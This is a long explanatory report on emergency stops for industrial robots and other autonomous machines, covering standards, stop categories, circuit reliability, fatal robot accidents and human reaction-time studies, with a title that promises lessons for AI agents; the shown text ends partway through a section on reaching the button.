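# Emergency stops on autonomous machines: where they failed, and what carries over to AI agents

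## What is an emergency stop, and what does it promise?

An emergency stop, or e-stop, is a control that lets a person halt a machine with one movement when something goes wrong. Most people know it as a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background, but it can also be a rope, a bar or a foot pedal. Factory robots have these buttons on the control desk and on the programmer's hand-held unit. Driverless cars and drones have their own stopping devices. "Kill switch" is the common name for any means of shutting down software, including AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. The terms are easiest to learn from the factory version because it is the most exactly defined.

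*Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts and that is meant to avert an arising hazard or reduce an existing one, whether to people, machinery or work in progress. Engineers cite the standard as ISO 13850.

Most of the general requirements describe what the person at the button can count on. The function must always be available and must override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine must halt without creating new hazards or needing further intervention, and no start command may take effect on the stopped machinery until someone resets the stop by hand. The design must also spare people from having to weigh the consequences before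 they press, a requirement already present in the second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006). Whoever presses the button need not know how the machine works or what it is doing, because a designer is supposed to have established beforehand that stopping is safe.

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary" measure and forbids designers to use it in place of guards and other safety functions. The first edition of its standard, *Safety of machinery* (1996), called it a "backup measure" and included a timeline that shows why. The timeline begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, and the device offers no protection before then. By that point the machine is already dangerous, and whatever should have kept people clear of it has failed or was never there.

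Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014), a handbook of safety circuits, states that an emergency stop is not a way of reducing risk. Taken literally, this conflicts with ISO, which requires an emergency stop only where it would reduce the risk (and exempts hand-held and hand-operated machines). Siemens most likely means that a designer has to bring the risk down to an acceptable level without counting the emergency stop.

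### One robot, several ways to stop it

A robot arm that loads a lathe inside a fenced cell halts if someone opens the gate or breaks the beam of a light curtain. This is a protective stop, and it happens without a person deciding to stop the arm. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, treats protective stops and emergency stops as separate functions that need separate inputs on every robot.

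Sometimes a programmer has to step inside the fence to teach the robot arm its path, with the gate safeguard disabled. The programmer then holds an enabling device, a kind of dead-man switch. The arm can move only while the programmer holds the switch in position, and in the ordinary teaching mode no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Letting go stops the arm, as does clenching the switch on the three-position type. An emergency stop, by contrast, works only if someone acts to halt the machine.

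Safe torque off (STO) is a function inside a motor's electronic drive that prevents the motor from producing torque. DGUV lists it among the standard safety functions of drives, along with safe stop 1, which slows the motor before removing torque. A button, a gate switch or an enabling device can trigger STO. STO does not brake the load or isolate the electrical supply.

An ordinary stop button may only send a command to the program that runs production. According to DGUV, such programs normally don't meet the requirements for safety functions, so robots have traditionally needed an independent protection system above them. An ordinary button also isn't required to override every operating mode or to stay down after being pressed.

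An emergency stop usually leaves the machine live. Siemens notes that it interrupts only the energy that can cause movement and leaves the machine connected to its source. Where the danger is electric shock, the right device is an "emergency off", which disconnects the supply. Before anyone reaches into the mechanism, the right procedure is lockout, in which workers isolate the machine from its energy sources and secure the isolating switch, typically with a padlock, so that nobody can turn it back on. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the United States workplace safety regulator, describes a maintenance worker who was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. OSHA lists missing or faulty lockout among the possible causes. Pressing the emergency stop would not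 have been an acceptable substitute, since ISO expressly says that it does not count as protection against unexpected start-up.

### Stop categories on a robot arm

The European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, EN 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the machine's power.

In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once and mechanical brakes clamp the joints. In DGUV's example of a jointed robot at maximum load and speed, the main joints turn another 17 to 63 degrees before stopping, depending on the joint, how far the arm is stretched out and the stop category. In category 0, the distance also depends on how hot, worn and dirty the brakes are, and each stop wears them a little more.

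In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered and brake the arm. Once the arm stops, the power goes off and the mechanical brakes hold it in place. This puts less strain on the machine but depends on the drive electronics, which normally have no safety rating. DGUV considers them unlikely to fail at the moment of an emergency stop. If they did, the arm could coast uncontrolled or even accelerate, so a safety-rated timer has to cut the power after a set interval, whether or not the arm has stopped.

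In a category 2 stop, the arm slows to a halt, and its motors stay powered. According to OSHA, this lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the switchgear. DGUV accepts category 2 for a protective stop, as long as a safety function monitors whether the arm stays still.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, a rule ISO had already set in 1996. The designer chooses between them by assessing the risks of the particular machine. Both categories end with the power off, so the rule depends on the assumption that a machine without power is at rest. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, provided its brakes hold.

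### From the palm to the motor

Engineers divide the path of a stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. Detection starts with electrical contacts behind the button. During normal running the contacts are closed and current flows through them, so interrupting the current by pulling out a plug has the same effect as pressing the button. The button separates the contacts through rigid parts rather than a spring, so the force of the hand opens them even if a surge has welded them shut. At the same moment the button latches in the pressed position. ISO's 1996 text rules out a button that can latch without sending the stop command, and if the device is faulty, sending the command takes priority over latching.

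Higher-grade emergency stop circuits have two channels, each with its own contacts and wires, so that one fault cannot disable the button. But a crushed cable can short the two channels together, and Siemens warns that a single faulty contact may then be enough to keep the stop from tripping. The evaluation unit, a safety relay or fail-safe controller, therefore checks continually for short circuits between the channels.

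When either channel opens, the evaluation unit switches off its outputs. This triggers the reaction, the release of two contactors, which are heavy-duty relays that carry the motor current. Either one can cut the power alone. Each contactor also has an auxiliary contact that cannot be closed while a main contact is closed. If a main contact has welded shut, the other contactor still stops the motor, but the monitoring circuit stays open and the evaluation unit will not switch the machine on again. The machine must therefore be repaired after the first fault, rather than running with one working contactor until a second fault disables the stop.

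Restarting the machine after an emergency stop takes two separate actions. Someone must release the button by hand at the device itself, which permits a restart but must not cause one, and then someone must press start. For the highest grades of emergency stop, Siemens prescribes a "monitored start", in which the evaluation unit checks for a change in the start signal, so a start button wedged down has no effect. According to the summary published with ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard also requires the machine's instructions to include an inspection before anything is reset.

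### What the failure rate covers

Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety circuits by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level a machine needs depends on whether an injury could be irreversible or fatal, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they can get out of the way. A machine with the worst answer on all three needs level e. DGUV reports that robots generally need level d, with a structure in which no single fault defeats the safety function.

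The level a circuit reaches depends on its probability of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the stop would not work when someone needed it. Engineers calculate this probability from how much of the circuit is duplicated, the expected time until a channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous faults that the circuit's own checks detect, and how well the circuit resists causes that would disable both channels at once.

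In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) quote the figures for a reference emergency-stop circuit from Siemens, their employer. The circuit has two sets of figures because a parallel standard, IEC 62061, prescribes a different calculation.

| Part of the circuit | Dangerous failures per hour (ISO 13849-1) | Dangerous failures per hour (IEC 62061) |
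|---|---|---|
| Detection: button and contacts | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: fail-safe controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The rates add up because a failure in any of the three parts defeats the stop. The first method gives a total of one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or some 15,500 years of continuous running. An owner running 15,500 such circuits continuously should therefore expect about one dangerous failure a year. The second method rates the same contactors five times worse, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but both totals qualify for the top grade. The figures apply only to these components, and Ding and colleagues stress that any other installation needs its own calculation.

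Rates like these describe component failures. Mistakes in design and software need other remedies, which *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) discusses alongside the calculation. Two larger issues fall entirely outside the calculation.

An emergency stop works only if somebody presses the button. Suppose a dangerous fault in the reference circuit could go unnoticed for a year. The chance of finding that the circuit had failed at the end of that year would be about 6 in 100,000. If people failed to press the button in one emergency out of a hundred, human failure would be more than 150 times as likely as circuit failure. Past a certain point, then, better relays make the person in the cell almost no safer. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and probably too low, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were quite wrong.

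The calculation also doesn't address whether standstill is safe. The two contactors are rated excellent for removing power, and the calculation assumes that removing power is the right thing to do. Ding and colleagues chose the example because their own machine, a walking humanoid robot, falls over when it loses power.

### What has to go right

Pressing an emergency stop prevents an injury only if six things happen in order. The chance of success is the product of their probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened, so it can't be higher than the smallest of the six.

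1. Someone notices the danger. ISO's definition leaves this part entirely to people.
2. The control is within reach. ISO's first edition called for a device at every operator station and wherever else a stop might be necessary, placed so that using it is not itself hazardous. The button also has to govern the right machinery. By default it stops the whole machine, and where designers divide a large installation into sections, ISO wants people to be able to tell which section each button covers.
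3. The signal arrives. Duplicated channels and monitoring serve this condition, and it is the one that the failure rates above chiefly measure.
4. The machine halts in time. Its stopping time is the reaction time of the controls, which is nearly constant, plus a braking time that varies with load, speed and how far the arm is stretched out.
5. The resulting state is safe. Cutting power does not remove energy already stored in a raised load, a spring, a pressurised cylinder or a charged capacitor. Sometimes part of the machine has to stay switched on for this reason, and ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, the device that grips a workpiece by magnetism.
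6. The state lasts until someone deliberately resets it. The latch and the separate start command provide for this, as long as nobody has found a way round them.

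## In robot accidents, why did the emergency stop not help?

Public statistics on robot accidents give a rough idea of how many people robots kill or injure and what those people were doing at the time, but they rarely show whether anyone pressed an emergency stop. The best evidence about the stops comes from a handful of investigations into single accidents.

### What the statistics count

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research agency for workplace safety. The federal census of fatal work injuries has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search missed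 descriptions that used other words, and Layne believes the total is too low. NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and a looser reading of the short descriptions could account for the 20 extra deaths.

Other records include fewer deaths. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, reports 27 between 1984 and 2013, found by searching OSHA's incident reports, while Layne found 32 in the shorter period from 1992 to 2012. Some deaths took years to surface. The CDC, the US public health agency, described a death in July 1984 as the country's first documented robot fatality (CDC, 1985), although a robot at a car plant had killed a worker in 1979.

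OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal, including one death from natural causes. The machines that killed people include a robotic palletiser in 2021, a spot-welding robot in 2022 and a robot arm in 2024.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims. Most involved a week or less off work, and about a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts. Yearly claims fell by about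 half over the period, but Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. The decline may mean that robots became safer or that fewer people worked near them.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) summarises the earliest surveys, which come from Sweden and Japan. In Sweden in 1977 there was one accident for every 40 robots. Of 36 Swedish injuries, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setting up. Unauthorised entry into the robot's working area was an important factor in 18 Japanese injury accidents. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies when it warns that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation. The warning is fair, although the Swedish injuries were split almost evenly. The pattern is stronger among the deaths Layne studied,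 where 24 of the 41 descriptions mention maintenance.

### The missing denominator

To measure how well emergency stops work, we would need to know how many emergencies required one and in how many of those it prevented harm. Neither number exists. If a worker presses the button and the arm stops before hitting a colleague, there is no injury, compensation claim or report to OSHA. The 41 deaths could have come from 50 emergencies or from 50,000. The Swedish ratio divides by the number of robots, not the number of emergencies. Even a factory that logged every button press would not know which presses had prevented an injury and which had only stopped a jammed conveyor.

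Even failures of emergency stops are hard to count. Layne coded the deaths for factors such as the type of robot, its mobility and whether maintenance was under way, and Suresh and colleagues coded the Ohio claims for cages and power, but neither recorded whether anyone used an emergency stop. The source records would hardly have allowed it. Each Ohio claim has a narrative of one to three sentences, and in a third of the claims the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot had power.

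Investigations contain more detail and can show how an emergency stop came to be useless. But they mostly cover fatal accidents, so they can't show how often this happens.

In a 2015 study of machinery in general, Yuvin Chinniah of Polytechnique Montréal analysed 106 reports on serious and fatal machine accidents in Quebec from 1990 to 2011. The study appears in the proceedings of DGUV's *8th International Conference Safety of Industrial Automated Systems*. The main causes included easy access to moving parts, missing guards and missing lockout. Failure of a safety control system caused none of the accidents. This fits the very low failure rates that engineers calculate for stop circuits, and it suggests looking for causes that those calculations leave out.

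### Colleagues who could not free the victim

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* gives a detailed account, but it is a magazine article written decades later, so the particulars deserve some caution. The robot stood behind a safety fence, and unhooking the fence would have cut its power. Urada climbed over instead and accidentally set the arm moving, and it crushed him. His colleagues outside the fence didn't know that opening it would turn the robot off, and they didn't know the robot's controls, so they could only watch until someone managed to shut it down.

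The fence was a protective stop and would have worked just as well as an emergency stop. But it looked nothing like a red button, and nobody had told the people standing next to it that it could stop the robot.

More is known about the death in July 1984, because NIOSH sent a team to the factory a month later. The victim, aged 34, had worked in die casting for 15 years and had finished a one-week robot course three weeks before. His robot took castings out of a die-cast machine, dipped them in a quench tank and put them into a trim press. Waist-high rails with an interlocked gate ran around the robot, but according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, they left gaps of 32 and 19 inches (81 and 48 centimetres) at the two ends. The man walked through one of the gaps or climbed over the rail, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. Because he didn't open the gate,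 the interlock didn't stop the robot.

The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post that the company had installed to keep the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed. The robot stalled against his chest but kept pushing because it had not finished its programmed movement.

The operator of the next machine couldn't see where the man was trapped. He heard the air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look, and then ran to fetch the foreman. When the director of manufacturing arrived, workers were trying to move the robot with its teach pendant, the hand-held unit used to program it. Several attempts failed. Someone brought a second pendant from another robot, and the director used it to release the man about 30 minutes after the robot had trapped him (Etherton and Collins, 1990, *Working with robots*).

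He died five days later from the death of brain tissue. Sanderson and colleagues report that the coroner saw no signs of crushing and that X-rays of his bones and organs showed nothing abnormal. The family declined an autopsy, so the cause is uncertain, but half an hour of pressure on his chest seems more likely to have killed him than the blow. If so, freeing him in the first few minutes might have saved him.

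The first pendant may have been broken, or the men who struggled with it may not have known how to use it. The second pendant worked, but a different person was holding it. The investigators' summary doesn't establish which explanation is right. It also omits where the nearest emergency stop was and whether anyone pressed it.

An emergency stop might not have been enough. It should have stopped the robot from continuing its movement, but the rescuers needed the robot to back away, and a robot in emergency stop doesn't respond to movement commands. Pressure left inside a hydraulic machine is a further problem. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction, which one American manufacturer had already developed.

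NIOSH concluded that the man's own behaviour may have been the major factor, since he had ignored his training and his colleagues' warnings. This seems too hard on him, because one of the gaps beside the interlocked gate was as wide as a doorway, and neither he nor the management had recognised the danger of the post. NIOSH's alert *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (December 1984) put more weight on what other people could do. It advised that whenever someone has to work within a robot's reach, a second worker who can turn the robot off should be present. Etherton and Collins later recommended the same precaution during maintenance, but warned that two people working together can confuse each other.

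### The same robot, ten months apart

Etherton and Collins also describe a death at an automotive parts plant on 11 October 1986. The operator was 51, had helped install the robot and had worked with it for nine years. The robot served three milling machines inside a fence that had two unguarded openings and an interlock on only half of its folding gate. He went in while the robot was running, and nobody knows why. The arm, making a normal programmed move, struck him in the chest, knocked him back onto a conveyor and pressed down on him.

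Ten months earlier the same robot had hit him on the back of the head in the same cell. That time he crawled out and went to the first-aid room. The company added the folding gate and told him again to stop the robot before going in.

Nobody saw the second accident. When co-workers found the worker, they entered through the interlocked gate, which should stop automatic operation, and used a teach pendant to raise the arm. They evidently knew what to do, but he had already suffocated under the pressure of the arm and had eight broken ribs.

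The changes the company made afterwards indicate what had been missing. It strung a taut cord through the workstation, so that a person inside could trip an emergency stop by pushing or pulling it. It added an emergency stop button to the teach pendant, which until then had none. It trained people who worked nearby, but not normally on the robot, in the basics of operating it in an emergency. It also set a time limit for each movement in the robot's program, so that the drive power went off automatically if the arm stalled or took too long. This time limit is a form of watchdog, and it is the only one of the four changes that would work if the victim were helpless and nobody else were in sight, although it would not lift the arm off him.

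The emergency stop cord would have helped the man killed in 1984 only if he had seen the arm coming or had a hand free after it pinned him. He was unlikely to have seen it. Sanderson and colleagues compared his death with four earlier ones in Japan and found that in all five, the robot had struck the victim from behind and pushed him against other equipment. In one of the Japanese cases, another worker started a welding robot while the unsuspecting victim was still within its reach. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a victim will see the danger and reach for the button.

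### A stop that ends when the obstacle goes

On 9 December 2015, at a water bottling plant in Washington State, a 45-year-old warehouse coordinator approached a driverless forklift that had already stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstacle. The forklift was a laser-guided vehicle, which navigates by bouncing laser light off reflectors around the warehouse. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) includes a photograph of the likely obstacle, a strip of plastic torn from pallet wrapping. Such strips often obstructed the sensors.

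*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs what probably happened next. The man bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors couldn't detect him, and pulled the plastic away. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed work, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

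The vehicle had two kinds of stop that looked the same from the outside. The obstacle stop lasted only as long as the sensors detected something, so clearing the obstacle restarted the vehicle. An emergency stop stays on until someone resets it, so removing the plastic would not have released it. The manufacturer's instructions therefore required workers to set the emergency stop before removing an obstacle.

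The man was close enough to press the emergency stop, but he had little reason to because the vehicle had already stopped. He may also not have known the manufacturer's rule, since the investigators recommended that employers write such rules into their own procedures and train workers in them. But an instruction is weak protection when these stops happen all the time. A designer could instead have made any obstacle stop longer than a few seconds latch, so that the vehicle stayed still until someone walked over and restarted it. A plant might well object to doing that for every stray piece of plastic.

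OSHA describes another accident with the same mechanism. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its signal, and the robot continued its program and struck him. The pattern may be common. Of the 17 maintenance deaths whose task Layne could identify, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, which people often do because a machine has halted.

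### A control worn at the waist

Demolition robots are remote-controlled machines that break up concrete. Schoonover and colleagues describe an operator who wore the control unit at his waist, connected to the machine by a wire. After repositioning the machine, he started moving its power cable without first putting the machine into emergency stop mode. He bumped the control unit against it, and the machine moved and crushed him between one of its stabilising legs and a wall.

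Having the controls with him was part of the trouble, because the unit that could stop the machine could also drive it, and the operator carried it into a space where an accidental knock was likely. In a second case, an operator was pressing the machine's breaker harder against the concrete when the machine shifted and a stabilising leg came down on his foot. He was standing in a tight spot between the machine and an excavation wall. A stop button might have helped the first man once the machine had begun to move, but the second probably had no time to press one.

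### Where to put the button

ISO requires that using a stop not be hazardous itself. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand.

In a paper in the same DGUV proceedings, Hiroyasu Ikeda of Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health describes an experiment to find the best position for an emergency stop button. Participants stood facing a lamp one and a half metres away and pressed the button when it lit up, while cameras tracked the arm. The button was on a mount with adjustable height and tilt. The first trial tested one right-handed man on nine positions. He was slower the further the button was from the centre, and slower for low buttons than for high ones. He also tended to be slower on his right side than on his left.

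Ikeda then tested five men, adjusting the distances for their shoulder height and arm length. In one example, a man took 0.71 seconds to press a button at full arm's length and 0.44 seconds when he stood half a metre closer. With everything else held constant, a button tilted at 45 degrees to the floor gave the fastest time in over 80 per cent of trials. When the other conditions also varied, the advantage was no longer clear, and Ikeda did not recommend an angle.

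All five participants knew that the lamp would light and what to do when it did, and the experiment measured how quickly they pressed the button, not how reliably. Still, moving the button around within arm's reach changed their response time by only about a quarter of a second, while in the 1984 accident ten minutes or more passed before anyone looked. A cord inside the cell, or a colleague who can see into it, helps far more than putting the button at the ideal angle.

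An emergency stop button is also no use if it stops the wrong machine. The cell in the 1986 accident held a robot, three milling machines and their conveyors. A rescuer would have had to guess whether the nearest button stopped the robot, one of the milling machines or everything. ISO's default, that a button stops the whole machine, removes the guesswork, but large installations often have sections that stop separately. None of the investigations above mentions a rescuer pressing the wrong button, so this danger is inferred and not based on a known case. Pressing every button in sight is sensible if the designers have made it safe.

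An unplugged teach pendant can also mislead a rescuer. If a pendant is wired into the stop circuit, unplugging it halts the robot, just as pressing its button would. A plant that wants to run the robot without the pendant therefore has to close the circuit some other way, for instance with a bridging plug. The unplugged pendant may then hang on its hook with a red button that looks the same as before but does nothing, and a rescuer who grabs it will lose time finding this out. Plants can address this cheaply by locking unplugged pendants away or using buttons that light up only when they are live.

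### A stop that travels with the worker

When the person is inside the cell and the button is outside, one solution is to let people carry the button. This is most attractive in highly automated plants, where workers have no fixed station and come only when something has gone wrong. In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024) built a portable stop that can move from one automated cell to the next. Each cell has its own radio base station. The messages carry codes that reveal errors and tampering, and encryption and authentication protect the link against outsiders.

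The button is briefly disconnected when the worker crosses from one cell to another, because it has to close its connection to the first base station before it can open one to the second. Beuster and colleagues measured how long this takes on a test bench, with cables and adjustable attenuators in place of the radio path. Reconnecting to one station took about half a second with a strong signal. At the weakest signal that still allowed a connection, it took almost three seconds on average and nearly six at worst. In good conditions, handovers between two stations took about a tenth of a second longer than reconnections. With a weak signal, 99 per cent of handovers were complete within 0.95 seconds. Halving the signal's power from there nearly doubled the average time, and Beuster and colleagues consider a signal that faint inadequate for many applications.

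The designer then has to decide what the machine should do while it receives no signal. If it stops at once, every crossing between cells causes a nuisance stop. If it waits long enough for the handover to finish, a press made during the gap may go unanswered for about a second. In that time, an arm moving at the 250 millimetres per second allowed for teaching would travel about 24 centimetres, and in automatic operation it would travel much further. Beuster and colleagues consider the system suitable where a quick communication check can re-arm the stop after each change of cell. For faster-moving uses, they propose a second radio in the device or location sensors that trigger the handover at a safe moment.

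Unlike a button bolted to a machine, a portable emergency stop can also stop the wrong machine. It acts on the cell whose base station it last joined, which near a boundary may not be the cell the user is looking at. If someone leaves it on a desk or lets its battery run down, it is as useless as an unplugged pendant.

A stop on a belt would have helped the two men pinned in 1984 and 1986 only if they were conscious and could reach it, and someone would still have had to move the robot off them. The warehouse worker in 2015 would have needed to press the stop while the forklift was standing still.

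## How much time passes between the danger and the standstill?

Someone holding a stop button can still be hurt if the machine reaches them before it stops. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) divides the time between the danger and the standstill into five parts: the person perceives the danger, decides to act and moves a hand to the button, then the controller responds and the brakes stop the arm.

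An arm at distance d that approaches at speed v arrives after d/v seconds, and all five parts have to fit into that time. At 25 centimetres and 25 centimetres per second, that is one second. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) count two ways for the person to fail: pressing too late, or mistaking the movement for a harmless one and not pressing at all. Nobody can do both in the same emergency, so the probability of failure is the sum of the two probabilities.

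### Noticing the movement

People usually need 50 to 200 milliseconds to perceive a clear signal, but a moving robot arm isn't always a clear signal. Helander and colleagues expect the time to depend on the arm's speed, size and direction, how well it stands out from the background, and what else the person is doing. A person facing the other way may not notice the arm at all. In all five deaths that Sanderson and colleagues compared, the robot struck the victim from behind.

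In a pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, each of nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move to a target and back 20 to 30 times. The arm went past the target three times, at random, and the man then had to hit a palm button. The arm overran by an average of 6 centimetres at a speed of 15 centimetres per second, and by 10.9 centimetres at 45 centimetres per second. The reaction times were about 400 milliseconds at the lower speed and 250 at the higher. These times match the overrun divided by the speed, so they appear to include the hand movement and any delay in the controls.

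Tripling the robot's speed less than doubled the overrun, because the men noticed fast movements sooner. Slowing a robot down therefore reduces the overrun, but by less than the change in speed alone would suggest.

*Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which eleven people each held down a button that was supposed to make a robot arm rise. Instead the arm came towards them, as if they had pressed the wrong button, and they had to let go to stop it. They took 0.53 seconds on average to let go, even though this required no reaching. Their times varied so much that two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds.

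The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association based its recommended speed for teaching a robot, 14 centimetres per second, on this result. A programmer's face may be only 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm. In 1.42 seconds, an arm moving at the Japanese speed travels 19.9 centimetres, just short of the face. The ISO and American standards allow 25 centimetres per second, a limit Helander and Karwan call "clearly arbitrary". At that speed, the arm travels 35.5 centimetres and hits the face. Neither distance includes braking.

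The Japanese figure doesn't leave much margin either. The reaction times can't follow a bell curve, because with this average and spread more than a tenth of them would be negative. A bell curve would put about one in 44 above 1.42 seconds, but the real distribution must have a long tail of slow reactions, and eleven people are too few to show how long it is.

Beauchamp (1989) tested less favourable conditions in *A study of human performance*. Five students and four industrial workers monitored a robot while doing another task. The arm overran further when the task took more attention, when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their vision, and when the light was only 10 lux, roughly that of a street at night. Above 100 lux, more light made no difference. Beauchamp recommended that robots without a dead-man switch move no faster than 17 centimetres per second near people, again assuming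 that people stay 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm.

That assumption may be too generous. Helander and Karwan also describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked students to stand as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. At 14 centimetres per second, the median distance they chose was 1.3 centimetres, but the arm would have moved 7.4 centimetres in the 0.53 seconds that Sugimoto's subjects needed on average. At 46 centimetres per second, they stood 19.5 centimetres away, and the arm would have moved 24. Students in a university laboratory may have trusted the researchers not to let the robot hit them, so factory workers might well stand further back.

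In the experiments that measured reactions, people were supposed to be watching the robot. The results don't apply to someone who is looking elsewhere, as the safety driver was when an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Deciding to press

Someone who notices an odd movement still has to judge whether it is dangerous, and most odd movements aren't. Helander and colleagues model this judgement with signal detection theory, the mathematics of choosing between two explanations of uncertain evidence. If the movement is dangerous, the person can press the stop button (a hit) or not press it (a miss). If the movement is safe, pressing is a false alarm and not pressing is correct.

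The strength of the evidence is a ratio. It expresses how much more likely the person would be to see this movement if it were dangerous than if it were safe. The best policy is to press whenever the ratio exceeds a threshold, β:

β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one.

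Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. The threshold is then 999 divided by 100, or about 10, so pressing the button is worthwhile only if the evidence is at least about ten times as likely when a movement is dangerous as when it is safe. Because danger is so rare, evidence at that threshold raises its probability only to about 1 per cent, and a person who follows this policy will press the button while still about 99 per cent sure that nothing is wrong.

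The number of dangerous movements this person catches depends on how different they look from safe ones. In the theory, d′ measures this difference as the gap between the average evidence from each kind of movement, in standard deviations. The table below uses Helander and Karwan's model with two invented inputs: a fairly clear difference (d′ = 3) and one dangerous movement in 1,000.

| Cost of a miss, in needless stops | Threshold β | Dangerous movements stopped | Safe movements stopped |
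|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 99% | 23% |

If a miss counts as much as 100 needless stops, even a person who makes the best possible decisions misses almost a quarter of the dangerous movements. If the movements were harder to tell apart (d′ = 2), that person would miss more than half. Catching nearly all of them, as in the last row, means more than 200 needless stops for every necessary one, which few factories would tolerate.

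A crushed hand is surely worse than 100 needless stops, but the person at the button may weigh them differently if restarting the robot is a nuisance and the supervisor complains each time. Helander and Karwan warn that pressure to keep the line moving can push the threshold for pressing the button too high. Managers can lower it again through their instructions and feedback. Better lighting and training instead make dangerous movements easier to recognise.

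ISO's requirement that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing makes sense in these terms. If a needless stop disrupted nothing, the threshold would be zero, and it would be right to press at the slightest doubt. Stops usually disrupt something, so the requirement describes an ideal more than a typical production line.

In earlier studies, human observers chose thresholds closer to 1 than the theory recommends. This means they press a little too readily when the best threshold is 10, but not readily enough when a miss would be catastrophic and the best threshold is 0.1.

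The theory also gives a reason to distrust laboratory reaction times. In the pilot experiment, about one movement in eight overran the target. If a miss is still counted as 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the best threshold would be about 0.07, so pressing would be the better choice even when the evidence favoured a normal movement by almost 14 to one. Someone who has watched a thousand normal movements since the last bad one needs far stronger evidence, and waiting for it takes time. Helander and Karwan recognised the problem and wanted to test their model properly in long sessions with rare signals, because frequent ones would soon stop being unexpected.

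### Reaching the button

Hand movements follow a rule known as Fitts' law, by which the time grows with the distance to the target and shrinks with the target's size. Helander and colleagues use this version:

time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

In the formula, D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 2.5 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres away, the formula gives a reach time of 0.26 to 0.44 seconds.

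Reaching for a button on a teach pendant takes less time because the hand is already close. For *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (1989), Collins tested twelve men aged 21 to 30. Each kept three fingers on a touch pad while he watched a robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, he let go of the pad and hit the emergency stop. Collins tried ten button positions and two diameters, half an inch and one inch (1.3 and 2.5 centimetres). Average times ranged from 0.11 seconds for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.17 seconds for a small one on the left side.

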